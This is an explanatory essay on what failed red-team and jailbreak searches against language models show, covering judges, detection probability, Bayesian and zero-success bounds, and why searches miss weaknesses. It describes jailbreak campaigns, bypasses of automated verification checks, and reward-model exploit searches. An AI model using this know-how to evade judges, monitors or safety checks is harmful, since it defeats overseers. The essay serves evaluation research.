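# What a failed adversarial search shows about robustness, and how to report it

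## What a failed attack leaves open

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to learn how it fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. In AI, the system is usually a language model trained to refuse certain requests. The typical attack is a jailbreak, which words or packages a request so that the model answers it anyway. Red-teamers can adapt their attacks to each model, whereas a benchmark uses the same fixed questions for every model.

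A successful jailbreak is fairly easy to interpret, but it is much less clear what we learn when a red team finds none, or only minor ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when the red team had limited access or resources.

### The parts of a search

An adversarial optimiser is a procedure, automated or guided by a person, that searches for inputs that score high on an attack goal. One run is a search, each input tried is a candidate, and the system under attack is the target. The target can be a bare model or a model together with the filters and monitors its developer has added. Some optimisers draw candidates from a pool and try them. Others work step by step, changing a candidate, checking the target's response, keeping the change if it helped, and repeating.

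Adversarial search looks for failures that ordinary testing would miss. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the arithmetic for a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the fault, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails.

The scoring objective is the rule for deciding whether a candidate counts as a success, and often how close it came. The judge applies that rule to an output, and can be a person, a few lines of code, or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the judge from the criteria it stands in for, which are what an ideal expert would rule about a reply. Experimenters want conclusions about the criteria, but they have only the judge's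 marks, and the judge often marks badly.

An attack can meet a judge's criterion without producing the behavior the judge is meant to detect. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, used a judge that only checked whether the output contained a chosen toxic word. It counted one attack as a success even though the model, after swearing, said it was kidding and offered its help as a polite assistant.

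For agents (models that can act through software tools), the judge needs evidence from outside the conversation, because an agent may say it has disclosed private data when it has not. *GreyZone* (2026) therefore requires proof that protected information reached an unauthorised recipient. It also separates failed attacks from runs with too little evidence to judge. A run that timed out, or in which the attack never reached the agent, does not show that the agent resisted.

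### When the scoring rule is the target

"Scoring objective" has a second use that is easily confused with the first. So far, the optimiser has attacked a model, and the rule has been used to score its attempts. An optimiser can also attack the rule itself, by searching for something that scores highly without deserving to.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a red-team exercise against automatic checks on the output of untrusted software. The red team built artefacts meant to make the checks pass false claims. All seven of its vacuous tests got past the checks at first, and none did after a fix. Two of its four attempts to bypass verification also succeeded before the fixes. Even before the fixes, the checks stopped all five spurious proofs and all 39 defects planted at a translation step.

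Attacks of this sort need a standard of merit separate from the scoring rule, because under the rule alone every high score is deserved. Here the experimenters had planted the defects, so they knew which verdicts were wrong. When an optimiser finds a high-scoring output that nobody planted, someone has to examine it and decide whether it deserved the score. Otherwise, the problem of interpretation is the same as for jailbreaks, since the five failed proofs, like five failed jailbreaks, might reflect a sound target or weak attempts.

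### One search, two objectives

Suppose a red team runs one search against a chat assistant with its safeguards switched on. The search tries 1,000 candidates, each a different way to package any request, and tests every candidate on the same set of disallowed requests. A candidate meets the easy objective if it draws at least one disallowed reply, and the harder objective if it draws usable answers to more than three-quarters of the set. Forty candidates meet the easy objective and none meets the harder one.

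Real evaluations work in much the same way. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks against each of several commercial models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of requests in at least one domain, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. It found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

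In 2023, Carlini and colleagues had to interpret a result much like the red team's zero in the example. Two automated attacks had mostly failed to make an aligned chat model emit toxic text (the better one succeeded at most 8 per cent of the time). They proposed that either the model was robust or the attacks were too weak to test it. In a follow-up on cases where they knew a solution existed, they found evidence that the attacks were too weak.

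In the example, the zero on the harder objective means that the assistant is robust on that objective, the search was too weak to beat it, or both. Showing that the search was weak therefore removes a reason for confidence in the assistant, but it does not give a reason to think the assistant can be beaten.

The 40 easy successes make it unlikely that the candidates never reached the target model or that the judge was incapable of recording a success. They leave open whether this search could have produced a candidate good enough for the harder objective, and whether the judge would have detected one. Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against 600 hand-labelled replies. It wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the failures as successes and missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes. If the judge in the example had those error rates, spread evenly over the replies, a candidate that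 drew usable answers to 90 per cent of the requests would measure at about 69 per cent, and the search would log it as a failure.

### Why success and failure weigh differently

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, work out the asymmetry for classifiers that label financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. The attacker tries to flip the label by rewriting a sentence without changing its meaning. A single rewrite that does this, called a witness, proves that the classifier is vulnerable at that sentence, however the attacker found it. If none of the rewrites on a list flips the label, a rewrite outside the list still might.

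They do show that if every permitted rewrite has a close neighbour among the candidates, a failed search approximately certifies robustness to changes slightly smaller than the attacker was allowed. But the number of candidates this requires grows exponentially with the number of independent directions in which a sentence can vary, and real searches try far fewer. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random jailbreaks from a space of more than 100 million valid combinations, which is fewer than one in 100,000.

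Which candidates a search tries can matter more than how many. Timm and colleagues also had an experienced red-teamer assemble 500 jailbreaks from the same building blocks. On Grok 4.5, 385 of these (77 per cent) were universal, compared with about 6 per cent of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46 and 2 per cent. The models and the 75 per cent bar were the same for both sets. So the number of successes, even when it is zero, depends on the search as well as the target.

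Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, observes that people can see a system fail but can never see that it is secure, because a system with no known vulnerability may have one that nobody has found yet. He concludes that no observation can refute a claim that a system is insecure either. A sceptic of red-teaming can therefore always answer a failed attack with "You didn't try hard enough", and Herley counts this immunity to refutation as a defect in the sceptic's claim.

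A successful attack, though, counts only if the judge was right to call it a success and the attack stayed within the rules the defender set. Carlini and colleagues insisted in 2019 that an attack which exceeds a defence's stated limits may be useful research but does not break that defence. A single success also shows only that a failure is possible, not how often it happens. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares likelihood ratios to show that finding no failures can be stronger evidence about frequency than observing one, provided the harm is common enough.

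### Unbeaten, untried, robust

An objective is *unbeaten* when nobody has recorded a success on it, even if nobody has tried.

An unbeaten objective is *untried* if it has never faced a search that would probably have succeeded had success been possible. This is stricter than the everyday sense of the word, so an objective can remain untried even after a million attempts if they were all of a kind that had little chance of working.

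A target is *robust* when no attack within a stated threat model and budget succeeds or, in a weaker version, when such attacks succeed less often than a stated rate. The threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2019 that without one, a claim of robustness is either unfalsifiable or trivially false. Limiting the claim to a particular attacker and budget partly answers Herley's complaint, because an attack can then refute the claim. But as Herley points out, a system can meet every goal its designers set and still fall to an attacker their threat model doesn't cover.

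In the invented example, the search did not beat the harder objective. How well the search tested that objective depends on how likely it was to find a strong candidate if one existed. The tallies of 40 and 0 do not give that likelihood or show that the system is robust.

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol need similar treatment. Timm and colleagues say that the result "does not guarantee security". They tested only static jailbreaks, which are fixed in advance. They left out methods that adjust an attack to the target's responses, which they describe as particularly effective against the most robust targets. Their evaluation therefore did not test whether an attacker using such methods could achieve the objective. This gap matters because many published defences against adversarial inputs seemed sound at first but failed when someone attacked them properly.

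### Three ways of being harder

A harder objective is one that fewer candidates can satisfy, and there are three quite different ways of making an objective harder.

A *stricter threshold* raises the pass mark on the same scale, such as requiring a candidate to succeed on three-quarters of the requests instead of producing just one disallowed reply. *Added conditions* keep the old requirement and add others. The judge that Timm and colleagues used scored each reply from 0 to 1 on three measures, and a reply counted only if it scored at least 0.75 for compliance, 0.75 for relevance, and 0.5 for the share of expected harmful content it contained. A reply that complied fully could still fail for being off topic.

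With a *stronger defence*, the rule stays the same and the target changes. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported from the UK AI Security Institute that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. He credits the improvement to engineering investment.

The difference matters for what one result implies about another. With a stricter threshold or added conditions, every success on the harder objective must also be a success on the easier one. The invented example combines the two: it demands a larger share of the requests, and it demands that the answers be usable. Any candidate that met the harder objective would have to be among the 40. A red team that suspects its judge of missing a success on the harder objective can start by rereading the replies to those 40, and can leave the other 960 alone if it trusts the judge on the easy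 objective. (This holds for one set of replies. Language models usually vary their answers from run to run, so a candidate that drew nothing on Monday may draw something on Tuesday.)

None of this carries over to a stronger defence. A candidate that failed against the old target may succeed against the new one, because the developer may have opened one gap while closing another. Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.3 with its successor, Grok 4.5. In biology, expert guidance found ten universal jailbreaks on the older model and none on the newer one. In the other four domains, the newer model had at least as many as the older one, and random search found more of them overall on the newer model. If both models were tested on the same 1,000 random candidates, as the method description suggests, some candidates that failed against the older model succeeded against the newer one.

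Suppose the developer in the example strengthens the assistant's safeguards. To save money, the red team reruns only the 40 candidates that had succeeded, and all 40 fail. The other 960 failed against the old safeguards, but nobody has tried them against the new ones.

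## How much evidence a failed attack carries

A failed search is evidence of safety only to the extent that the search was more likely to succeed against a weak target than a safe one. The strength of the evidence depends on the detection probability, q1, which is the chance that the search succeeds against a weak target, and on q0, the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. The search therefore fails with probability 1 − q1 against a weak target and 1 − q0 against an acceptably safe one.

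### From a failure to a probability

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new information arrives, is simplest in odds. (Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 80 per cent is odds of 4 to 1.) After a failed search:

posterior odds of weakness = prior odds × (1 − q1) / (1 − q0)

The prior odds are the evaluator's odds before the search. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the failure should not change the odds, and the closer it is to 0, the more reassuring the failure is.

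Return to the red team that tried 1,000 candidates and never met the harder objective, which required usable answers to more than three-quarters of the requests. Suppose the team had thought beforehand that there was an 80 per cent chance that the objective was beatable. Suppose also that q0 is 0, so the search never records a success unless the objective really is beatable. (An error-prone judge need not spoil this assumption, because a few wrongly flagged replies cannot lift a candidate over three-quarters of the requests.)

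If 80 of 100 assistants like this one are beatable and q1 is 10 per cent, the search beats 8 of the 80 and fails against the other 72. It also fails against the 20 that nobody could beat, so 72 of the 92 failures, or 78 per cent, involve a beatable assistant. A failed search therefore lowers the team's estimate of the probability that its assistant is beatable only slightly, from 80 to 78 per cent.

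| q1 | Likelihood ratio | Probability of weakness after a failure, from 80% | From 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 78% | 18% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 67% | 11% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 29% | 2% |

If a search would have found a weakness nine times out of ten, its failure cuts the odds that the weakness exists tenfold. A team that strongly suspected the weakness, at 80 per cent, would still put it at 29 per cent after the search, while a colleague who started at 20 per cent would end at 2 per cent. They disagree about how likely the assistant is to have the weakness, but they agree on the tenfold cut, so the likelihood ratio is a better measure of what the search contributed than either final probability.

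### Why hardening the objective pulls two ways

Making an objective harder reduces the chance that anyone can achieve it. It also lowers q1, the probability that a given search succeeds if success is possible, so a failed search provides less evidence of robustness.

A search's chance of success can fall steeply as the objective gets harder. Suppose the search draws 1,000 candidates at random from a large pool. If one candidate in 1,000 in the pool meets the objective, the chance of drawing at least one is 63 per cent. If the evaluators make the objective harder, so that only one in 10,000 meets it, the chance drops to about 10 per cent, and at one in 100,000 it is 1 per cent, even though the objective can still be met.

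Suppose two red teams each test one objective on separate copies of an assistant, without knowing each other's results. The first team tests an easy objective, which it thinks is 80 per cent likely to be beatable, with a q1 of 90 per cent. After its search fails, its estimate drops to 29 per cent. The second team tests a harder objective, which it thinks is only 40 per cent likely to be beatable, with a q1 of 10 per cent. After its search fails, its estimate drops only to 37.5 per cent. The second team already had nearly all of its confidence in the assistant before it ran the search.

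Suppose the harder objective is a stricter version of the easy one, so that any attack that meets the harder objective also meets the easy one. The first team must then put the chance that the harder objective can be met at no more than 29 per cent, even though the team never tested it. In this example, failing at the easy objective is better evidence about the harder one than failing at the harder one is. The red team with the 1,000 candidates cannot reason this way, because 40 of its candidates met the easy objective.

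### The dispute over absence of evidence

A failed search can be evidence of robustness, for example when its q1 is 99 per cent. The common objection that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence would, taken literally, make every failed search worthless.

In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) object that medical researchers often call a trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between two treatments. The label wrongly suggests that the trial has shown there is no difference, which most trials are too small to do. Altman and Bland cite a review of 71 "negative" trials from 1978–9, of which only 30 per cent were large enough to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting even a 50 per cent difference in effectiveness.

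One of their examples is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested they needed 1,800. With so few, they had a 5 per cent chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about was real. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective. But at the usual threshold, a trial of two equally good treatments also gives a significant result about 5 per cent of the time. In red-teaming terms, q1 and q0 were both about 5 per cent, so the likelihood ratio was about 1 and the finding of no significant difference was not evidence either way.

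Bayesians can accept all of this and still reject the slogan as a general rule. In an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that a prior probability is a weighted average of the probabilities one would hold after seeing a sign and after not seeing it. If finding a jailbreak would raise the probability of weakness, failing to find one must lower it. With a q1 of 10 per cent, the red team has an 8 per cent chance of success, which would raise its estimate to 100 per cent, and a 92 per cent chance of failure, which would lower it to 78 per cent. The weighted average is the original 80 per cent. Yudkowsky adds that the drop is very small when the sign was unlikely to appear anyway, as with gaps in the fossil record. Elliott Sober's philosophy paper *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009) also discusses fossils, along with fishing and firing squads.

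Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that absence of evidence counts only when researchers strongly expected to find something. Scientists who study the deep past rarely expect this, yet they routinely appeal to missing evidence. Brewer argues that they are entitled to, because doing so helps them investigate auxiliary hypotheses. This does little to undermine the odds formula, which already gives a weak search a little weight. But it is sensible advice for a red team, because any reassurance from a failed attack depends on the auxiliary hypothesis that the search could have succeeded, and the team can test that hypothesis.

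The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo sets a stricter standard in *Severe Testing* (2025). She holds that data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that probably would have exposed it if it were false. She calls this probability the severity of the test. If a search can only succeed or fail, and it fails, the claim "this objective cannot be beaten" passes with a severity of q1.

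Severity also shows which claims a null result supports. One of Mayo's examples tests whether the mean temperature of a body of water exceeds 150 degrees, using 100 readings whose average has a standard error of 1 degree. Suppose the readings average 151, which is too close to 150 to be statistically significant. If the true mean were 153, the average would have been higher than 151 about 98 per cent of the time, so the result is good evidence that the mean is below 153. If the true mean were 151.5, the average would have been higher than 151 only 69 per cent of the time, so it is much weaker evidence that the mean is below 151.5.

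Altman and Bland, the Bayesians and Mayo therefore agree on the main practical point. A failure to find something is good evidence of absence when the search would probably have found it, and poor evidence when it would not. Mayo says outright that if a test has high power to detect a meaningful effect, then failing to detect one is evidence that there is none. (Power is the statistician's name for q1.)

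Bayesians and Mayo disagree about what to believe after a weak search. Severity measures how well someone has probed a claim, and Mayo does not combine it with a prior to calculate the probability that the claim is true. If everyone expected an objective to be unbeatable, a Bayesian can remain confident after a search with a q1 of 1 per cent. Mayo would call the claim poorly tested, however plausible it is, and the objective would still count as *untried*.

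They also disagree about how much the way a test was run matters once the data are in. Suppose the best of 1,000 candidates drew usable answers to 60 per cent of the requests, and the red team then announced that no candidate had reached 75 per cent. Because the team set the threshold above its own best score, the search was bound to fail on that objective however weak the assistant was, so the test's severity is zero. A Bayesian who accounts for how the team chose the threshold will also give the announcement no weight, though the scores themselves still carry information. Mayo objects that Bayes factors, the likelihood ratios that many Bayesians use as tests, leave such choices out. The Bayesians she is answering accept that their measure ignores, for example, a researcher's decision about when to stop collecting data.

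### What zero successes bound

An evaluator who knows neither q1 nor a sensible prior can still draw a more modest conclusion about how often attempts of this kind succeed. Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, agree that researchers with a non-significant result should acknowledge the range of findings compatible with it. For a search with no successes, that range runs from zero to a limit the evaluator can calculate.

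If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 per cent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is very close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised it in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, and recommended it for n above 30. At n = 30 the rule gives 10 per cent, where the exact limit is 9.5 per cent, and at n = 10 it gives 30 per cent instead of 26.

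For the red team's 1,000 candidates, the limit is 0.3 per cent. If more than 0.3 per cent of candidates drawn this way met the harder objective, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would have been less than 5 per cent. The textbook interval for a proportion doesn't work here because its width depends on the observed rate. After no successes, it runs from zero to zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that the common approximate methods cannot be applied when no adverse events have occurred, and that clinical studies often omit the interval.

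Computer security researchers use the same calculation. *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (Li, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that extract secrets from a processor through clues such as how long an operation takes. The researchers ask how much noise a defender must add to be 99 per cent confident that an attacker has less than a 1 per cent chance of success. By their formula, 459 runs that all failed would give that confidence. The runs must be independent, and the attacker must follow one fixed strategy, though it may have branches. They also say that the method covers only known attacks.

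The 95 per cent limit does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below 0.3 per cent. Calculating that probability requires a prior, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to be neutral can give conflicting advice. After 1,000 failures, a uniform prior (all rates equally likely) gives a 95 per cent limit of 0.30 per cent and an average rate of 0.10 per cent. The Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice, gives 0.19 and 0.05 per cent. The paper recommends basing the prior on whatever real information is available.

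Combining several upper limits also compounds their pessimism, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts in each of five domains and never succeeds. Adding the five 95 per cent upper limits of 0.3 per cent gives 1.5 per cent for the sum of the five success rates. But if the sum were that high, 5,000 failures in a row would be extraordinarily unlikely. The correct 95 per cent limit on the sum is still about 0.3 per cent.

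These limits apply only to the success rate of candidates drawn the way the search drew them, not to the best attack available. If the pool held 100 million combinations, about as many as Timm and colleagues had, a success rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 300,000 working jailbreaks. An attacker needs only one, and an expert like theirs does not have to draw at random.

Kaur shows formally that a clean result limits the average rate of harm over the inputs the test samples, but not over the inputs a deployed model receives, because the harm may come from inputs that users send all the time and the test almost never samples. When Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. That comparison covers ordinary use, so it does not show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks. Kaur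 knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

### What counts as one trial

The rule of three requires independent trials, and a log of 1,000 attempts may contain far fewer than 1,000 of them. In an adaptive search, the attempts depend on one another and their chances of success change. Kaur treats the whole campaign as a single trial, even if an expert sends 100 probes, each shaped by the last. A second trial has to start again with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the theory in their own favour by counting probes as trials.

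This makes the limits much looser. Five failed campaigns give an exact 95 per cent upper limit of 45 per cent on the campaign's success rate. A campaign that nearly always beats weak targets needs few repetitions, but the evidence then comes from its high q1, not from the number of prompts.

Fresh starts do not remove every dependence between campaigns either. Suppose the team thinks its optimiser is equally likely to be strong, with a q1 of 90 per cent, or feeble, with a q1 of 10 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, so one failure lowers its estimate that the target is weak from 80 to 67 per cent, as in the table. If five campaigns fail and the team treats each as an independent trial at 50 per cent, it gets 11 per cent. The correct figure is 54 per cent, because five failures are also evidence that the optimiser is feeble. Repeating a search of unknown strength soon adds little information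 about the target.

Paraphrases cause a similar problem. Suppose the 1,000 candidates are really 40 templates with 25 paraphrases of each. If one version of a template fails, the others are likely to fail too. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 1,000 candidates count as about 294 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.3 to about 1 per cent. Kaur calls this a first-order heuristic and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from template to template and gives a limit of about 0.6 per cent here. If paraphrases of a template always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 40 trials, and the limit would be 7 per cent.

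Evaluators also have to say what they are counting. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, and did not report how many of those were harmful, so readers cannot work out the rate per response, which is the one that matters to users.

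Attempts that never reach the target do not belong in n. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs in which language models acted as penetration testers. An earlier draft reported a 42 per cent refusal rate for Claude Sonnet, but an audit found that all 91 apparent refusals were capacity failures in Anthropic's API, through which the experimenters reached the model.

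### Kaur's evidential ceiling

Kaur combines the likelihood ratio and the zero-success bound in a theory of what a red-team evaluation can establish. The paper is a single-author preprint from July 2026, written at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory. Kaur calls the mathematics elementary and claims that only its consequences for evaluation design are new.

The *evidential ceiling* is the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk under a fixed testing budget. Evidence of safety and evidence of danger have separate ceilings. For a fixed set of prompts, the most reassuring possible result is no harmful outputs, and rescoring the same outputs cannot push the evidence past the ceiling. Kaur measures evidence in bits, and each bit in favour of safety halves the odds of elevated risk.

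AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model produces no harmful output on any of them, the result carries 3.78 bits of evidence that its rate of harmful output is 0.5 per cent rather than 1 per cent, which cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. The same result carries 0.38 bits of evidence that the rate is 0.05 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent, which multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77. For 0.005 per cent rather than 0.01 per cent, it carries 0.04 bits. The evidence weakens as the harm gets rarer because 520 prompts are then more likely to produce no harmful output at either rate.

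Kaur uses this to calculate how many prompts an evaluator needs. Halving the odds that the rate is 1 per cent rather than 0.5 per cent takes 138 prompts with no successful attack, and cutting them tenfold takes 458. If the two rates are 0.01 and 0.005 per cent, halving the odds takes 13,862. An evaluator limited to 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds this way once the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that evaluators should then look for other kinds of evidence instead of building a bigger benchmark. The rate depends on the scoring rule as well as the model. A judge that also flags borderline replies raises it, and a harder objective lowers it, so making the objective harder can reduce a category's rate until finding no successful attacks is no longer informative.

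The theory also identifies when a clean sheet is stronger evidence than a single observed harm. With 520 prompts, and again comparing a rate with half that rate, the two carry equal evidence when the higher rate is 0.133 per cent. Above that, Kaur calls the clean sheet the stronger evidence. The leading example is a rate of 1 per cent, at which a clean sheet carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harm. The arithmetic is right, but the example is easy to misread because both results favour the lower rate. On average, 520 prompts would produce about five harms at a rate of 1 per cent, and between two and three at half that rate. A single harm is fewer than either, so it favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly 7.

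Kaur does state that above twice the crossing rate, a single harm becomes evidence of safety rather than danger. The result is therefore much narrower than the abstract suggests, because a clean sheet outweighs a harm that points towards danger only when the higher rate is between about 0.13 and 0.27 per cent. At 0.2 per cent, for instance, a clean sheet carries 0.75 bits towards safety and one harm carries 0.25 bits towards danger.

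The same formula covers adaptive campaigns, with q1 and q0 in place of the two harm rates. If a campaign beats 90 per cent of weak targets and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, its failure carries 3.17 bits, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts testing for a 0.1 per cent rate. If a second campaign beats 90 per cent of weak targets and 85 per cent of acceptable ones, its failure carries only 0.58 bits. For a team that began with an 80 per cent probability that the target is weak, one failure lowers that probability to 31 per cent with the first campaign and 73 per cent with the second. The two campaigns have the same attack success rate on weak targets, but the first discriminates better between weak targets and acceptable ones.

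In the caption to the table of these cases, Kaur mistakenly states that the evidence from one run of the discriminating campaign and five runs of the other differs by two orders of magnitude. The table gives 3.17 bits for the first and 2.92 for the second, so the discriminating campaign provides about 5 times as much evidence per run. Recalculation confirms the other figures quoted here.

The number of bits needed depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, Kaur's rule is to release only when the odds of elevated risk are at most 1 to L. A team that starts at 80 per cent (odds of 4 to 1) and sets L at 100 has to cut the odds by a factor of 400. That would take three independent failures of the discriminating campaign, or 15 of the other.

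Kaur's theory compares two specific rates, and Mayo objects to such comparisons when other possibilities remain open. In one of her examples, a single white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so gives overwhelming relative support to "90 per cent of swans are white", a claim it has hardly tested. Red-teamers could likewise mistake strong relative support for a thorough test. Suppose an evaluator sets elevated risk at 10 per cent and acceptable risk at 0.1 per cent, then finds no failures on 100 prompts. The result favours acceptable risk by a factor of about 34,000. Yet a model that fails on 2 per cent of prompts, 20 times the acceptable rate, would produce the same result 13 per cent of the time. Kaur mostly compares a rate with half that rate, which leaves less room for this mistake, but the formula allows any pair. The upper limit of about 3 per cent is a useful check on the ratio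 because it does not depend on which two rates the evaluator picked.

Kaur claims that when the question is whether a model can produce a harmful output under any procedure, a null result has a likelihood ratio of about 1 however large n is. This is overstated, because it is true only when successes are so rare that the sample is unlikely to contain one. If one attempt in 100,000 would succeed, a million independent failures give a ratio of about 0.00005, which is very strong evidence against a weakness of that size. The same failures would not rule out a weakness that shows up once in a billion attempts.

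Kaur assumes independent trials throughout. The most important open question, according to Kaur, is whether adaptive methods can find rare harms in fewer attempts than the formulas require. The campaign rates of 90, 85 and 10 per cent are illustrations, not measurements. To measure q1, a team has to run its search on a target known to be weak, and Kaur finds that laboratories often build such targets but almost never publish the rate. Estimating q0 is harder because it requires a target that everyone already accepts as safe.

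## Why a search can fail when a weakness exists

A search detects a weakness only if four things go right in the same run. The search must be able to generate an input that works, and its scores must guide it to that input before the budget runs out. The target must behave in the test as it would in use, and the judge must record the success. The detection probability q1 is the chance that all four happen. If each has an 80 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones happened, q1 is only 41 per cent.

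### No signal short of success

A step-by-step optimiser needs scores that separate better failures from worse ones. When every candidate short of full success scores zero, no small change raises the score, and the search amounts to guessing. Suppose an attack needs ten particular words in ten positions, with 50 options for each. An optimiser scored on the number of correct words can settle them one at a time, in at most 500 tries. If the score stays at zero until all ten are correct, the optimiser has to guess among nearly 100 quadrillion combinations.

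Language-model judges often give scores of this all-or-nothing kind. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, built an attack that maximises a judge's rating of how harmful the model's replies are. The ratings were nearly always close to 0 or 1, which gave the attack little guidance, so they had the judge rate the openings of replies as well. They also had the attack reuse any harmful reply it found as a target for later steps. When they added the attack's components one at a time on Llama 3 8B, reusing harmful replies raised the success rate from 34 to 56 per cent. In one run, a harmful reply turned up by chance at step 7, and by step 17 the model's most probable reply was harmful too. A run that doesn't happen to find a harmful reply early has much less to guide it.

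The way a score combines its ingredients matters too. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a language model, the Hacker, to find replies that a reward model overrates. (A reward model learns from people's preferences to score replies, and developers use it to train chat models.) A second program, the Auditor, estimates the probability that a high-scoring reply is genuinely good. The Hacker needs a high score from both, and the experimenters compared three ways of combining them:

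| What the Hacker maximises | Yield of verified exploits |
|---|---|
| Reward multiplied by a power of the Auditor's probability (the "gated" reward) | 0.44 |
| Reward minus a penalty proportional to the Auditor's doubt | 0.63 |
| Reward plus a multiple of the logarithm of the Auditor's probability | 0.71 |

Beigi and colleagues explain that multiplication favours replies that do well on both counts, which draws the Hacker towards ordinary good answers. But the logarithmic objective also favours those replies, so this can't be the whole explanation. The formulas suggest another reason, which is that only the logarithmic version raises the score much for a slightly better disguise. If a small change raises the Auditor's estimate of the chance that an exploit is genuine from 5 to 10 per cent, then with a reward of 1 and the settings the paper uses elsewhere, the gated score rises by less than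 0.01, the penalty version by 0.025 and the logarithmic version by 0.35. An evaluator who ran only the gated version would have found fewer exploits in the same reward model.

Another way to get a signal is to start on an easier opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go-playing programs. At the start of training, an adversary loses every game against full-strength KataGo, and if only the result counts, every loss earns the same reward. So they started the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as its win rate rose. The finished adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength. This win rate shows that a staged search can succeed here, but measuring how much the staging contributed would require a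 comparison with direct training on the same budget.

An evaluator can detect a missing signal by plotting every candidate's score in the order the search tried them. If the scores stay at the bottom of the scale throughout, the optimiser had no signal to follow, and its 10,000 steps provide about as much evidence of robustness as 10,000 random guesses.

### Gradients that mislead

An attacker with access to a model's internals can do better than trial and error. Many attacks follow the gradient of the score, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input would raise the score fastest. These attacks fail if the gradient is missing or points the wrong way, even when a successful input is close by.

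This problem first became prominent in research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier mislabel it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven appeared strong because their gradients were unusable. They then designed attacks that defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, while staying within each paper's threat model.

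They called the phenomenon *obfuscated gradients* and described three forms. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step in the defence is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the input or the network, so a gradient computed from one random draw may be wrong for the next. Vanishing and exploding gradients occur in very long chains of computation, where the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large.

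Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs. In each, an attack does worse than it should if its optimiser is working:

- Attacks that take a single step do better than attacks that take many.
- Attackers who cannot see inside the model do better than attackers who can.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- Allowing larger changes to the image does not raise the success rate.
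- Allowing unlimited changes does not raise it to 100 per cent, although an attacker who can turn any image into any other must be able to get it mislabelled.

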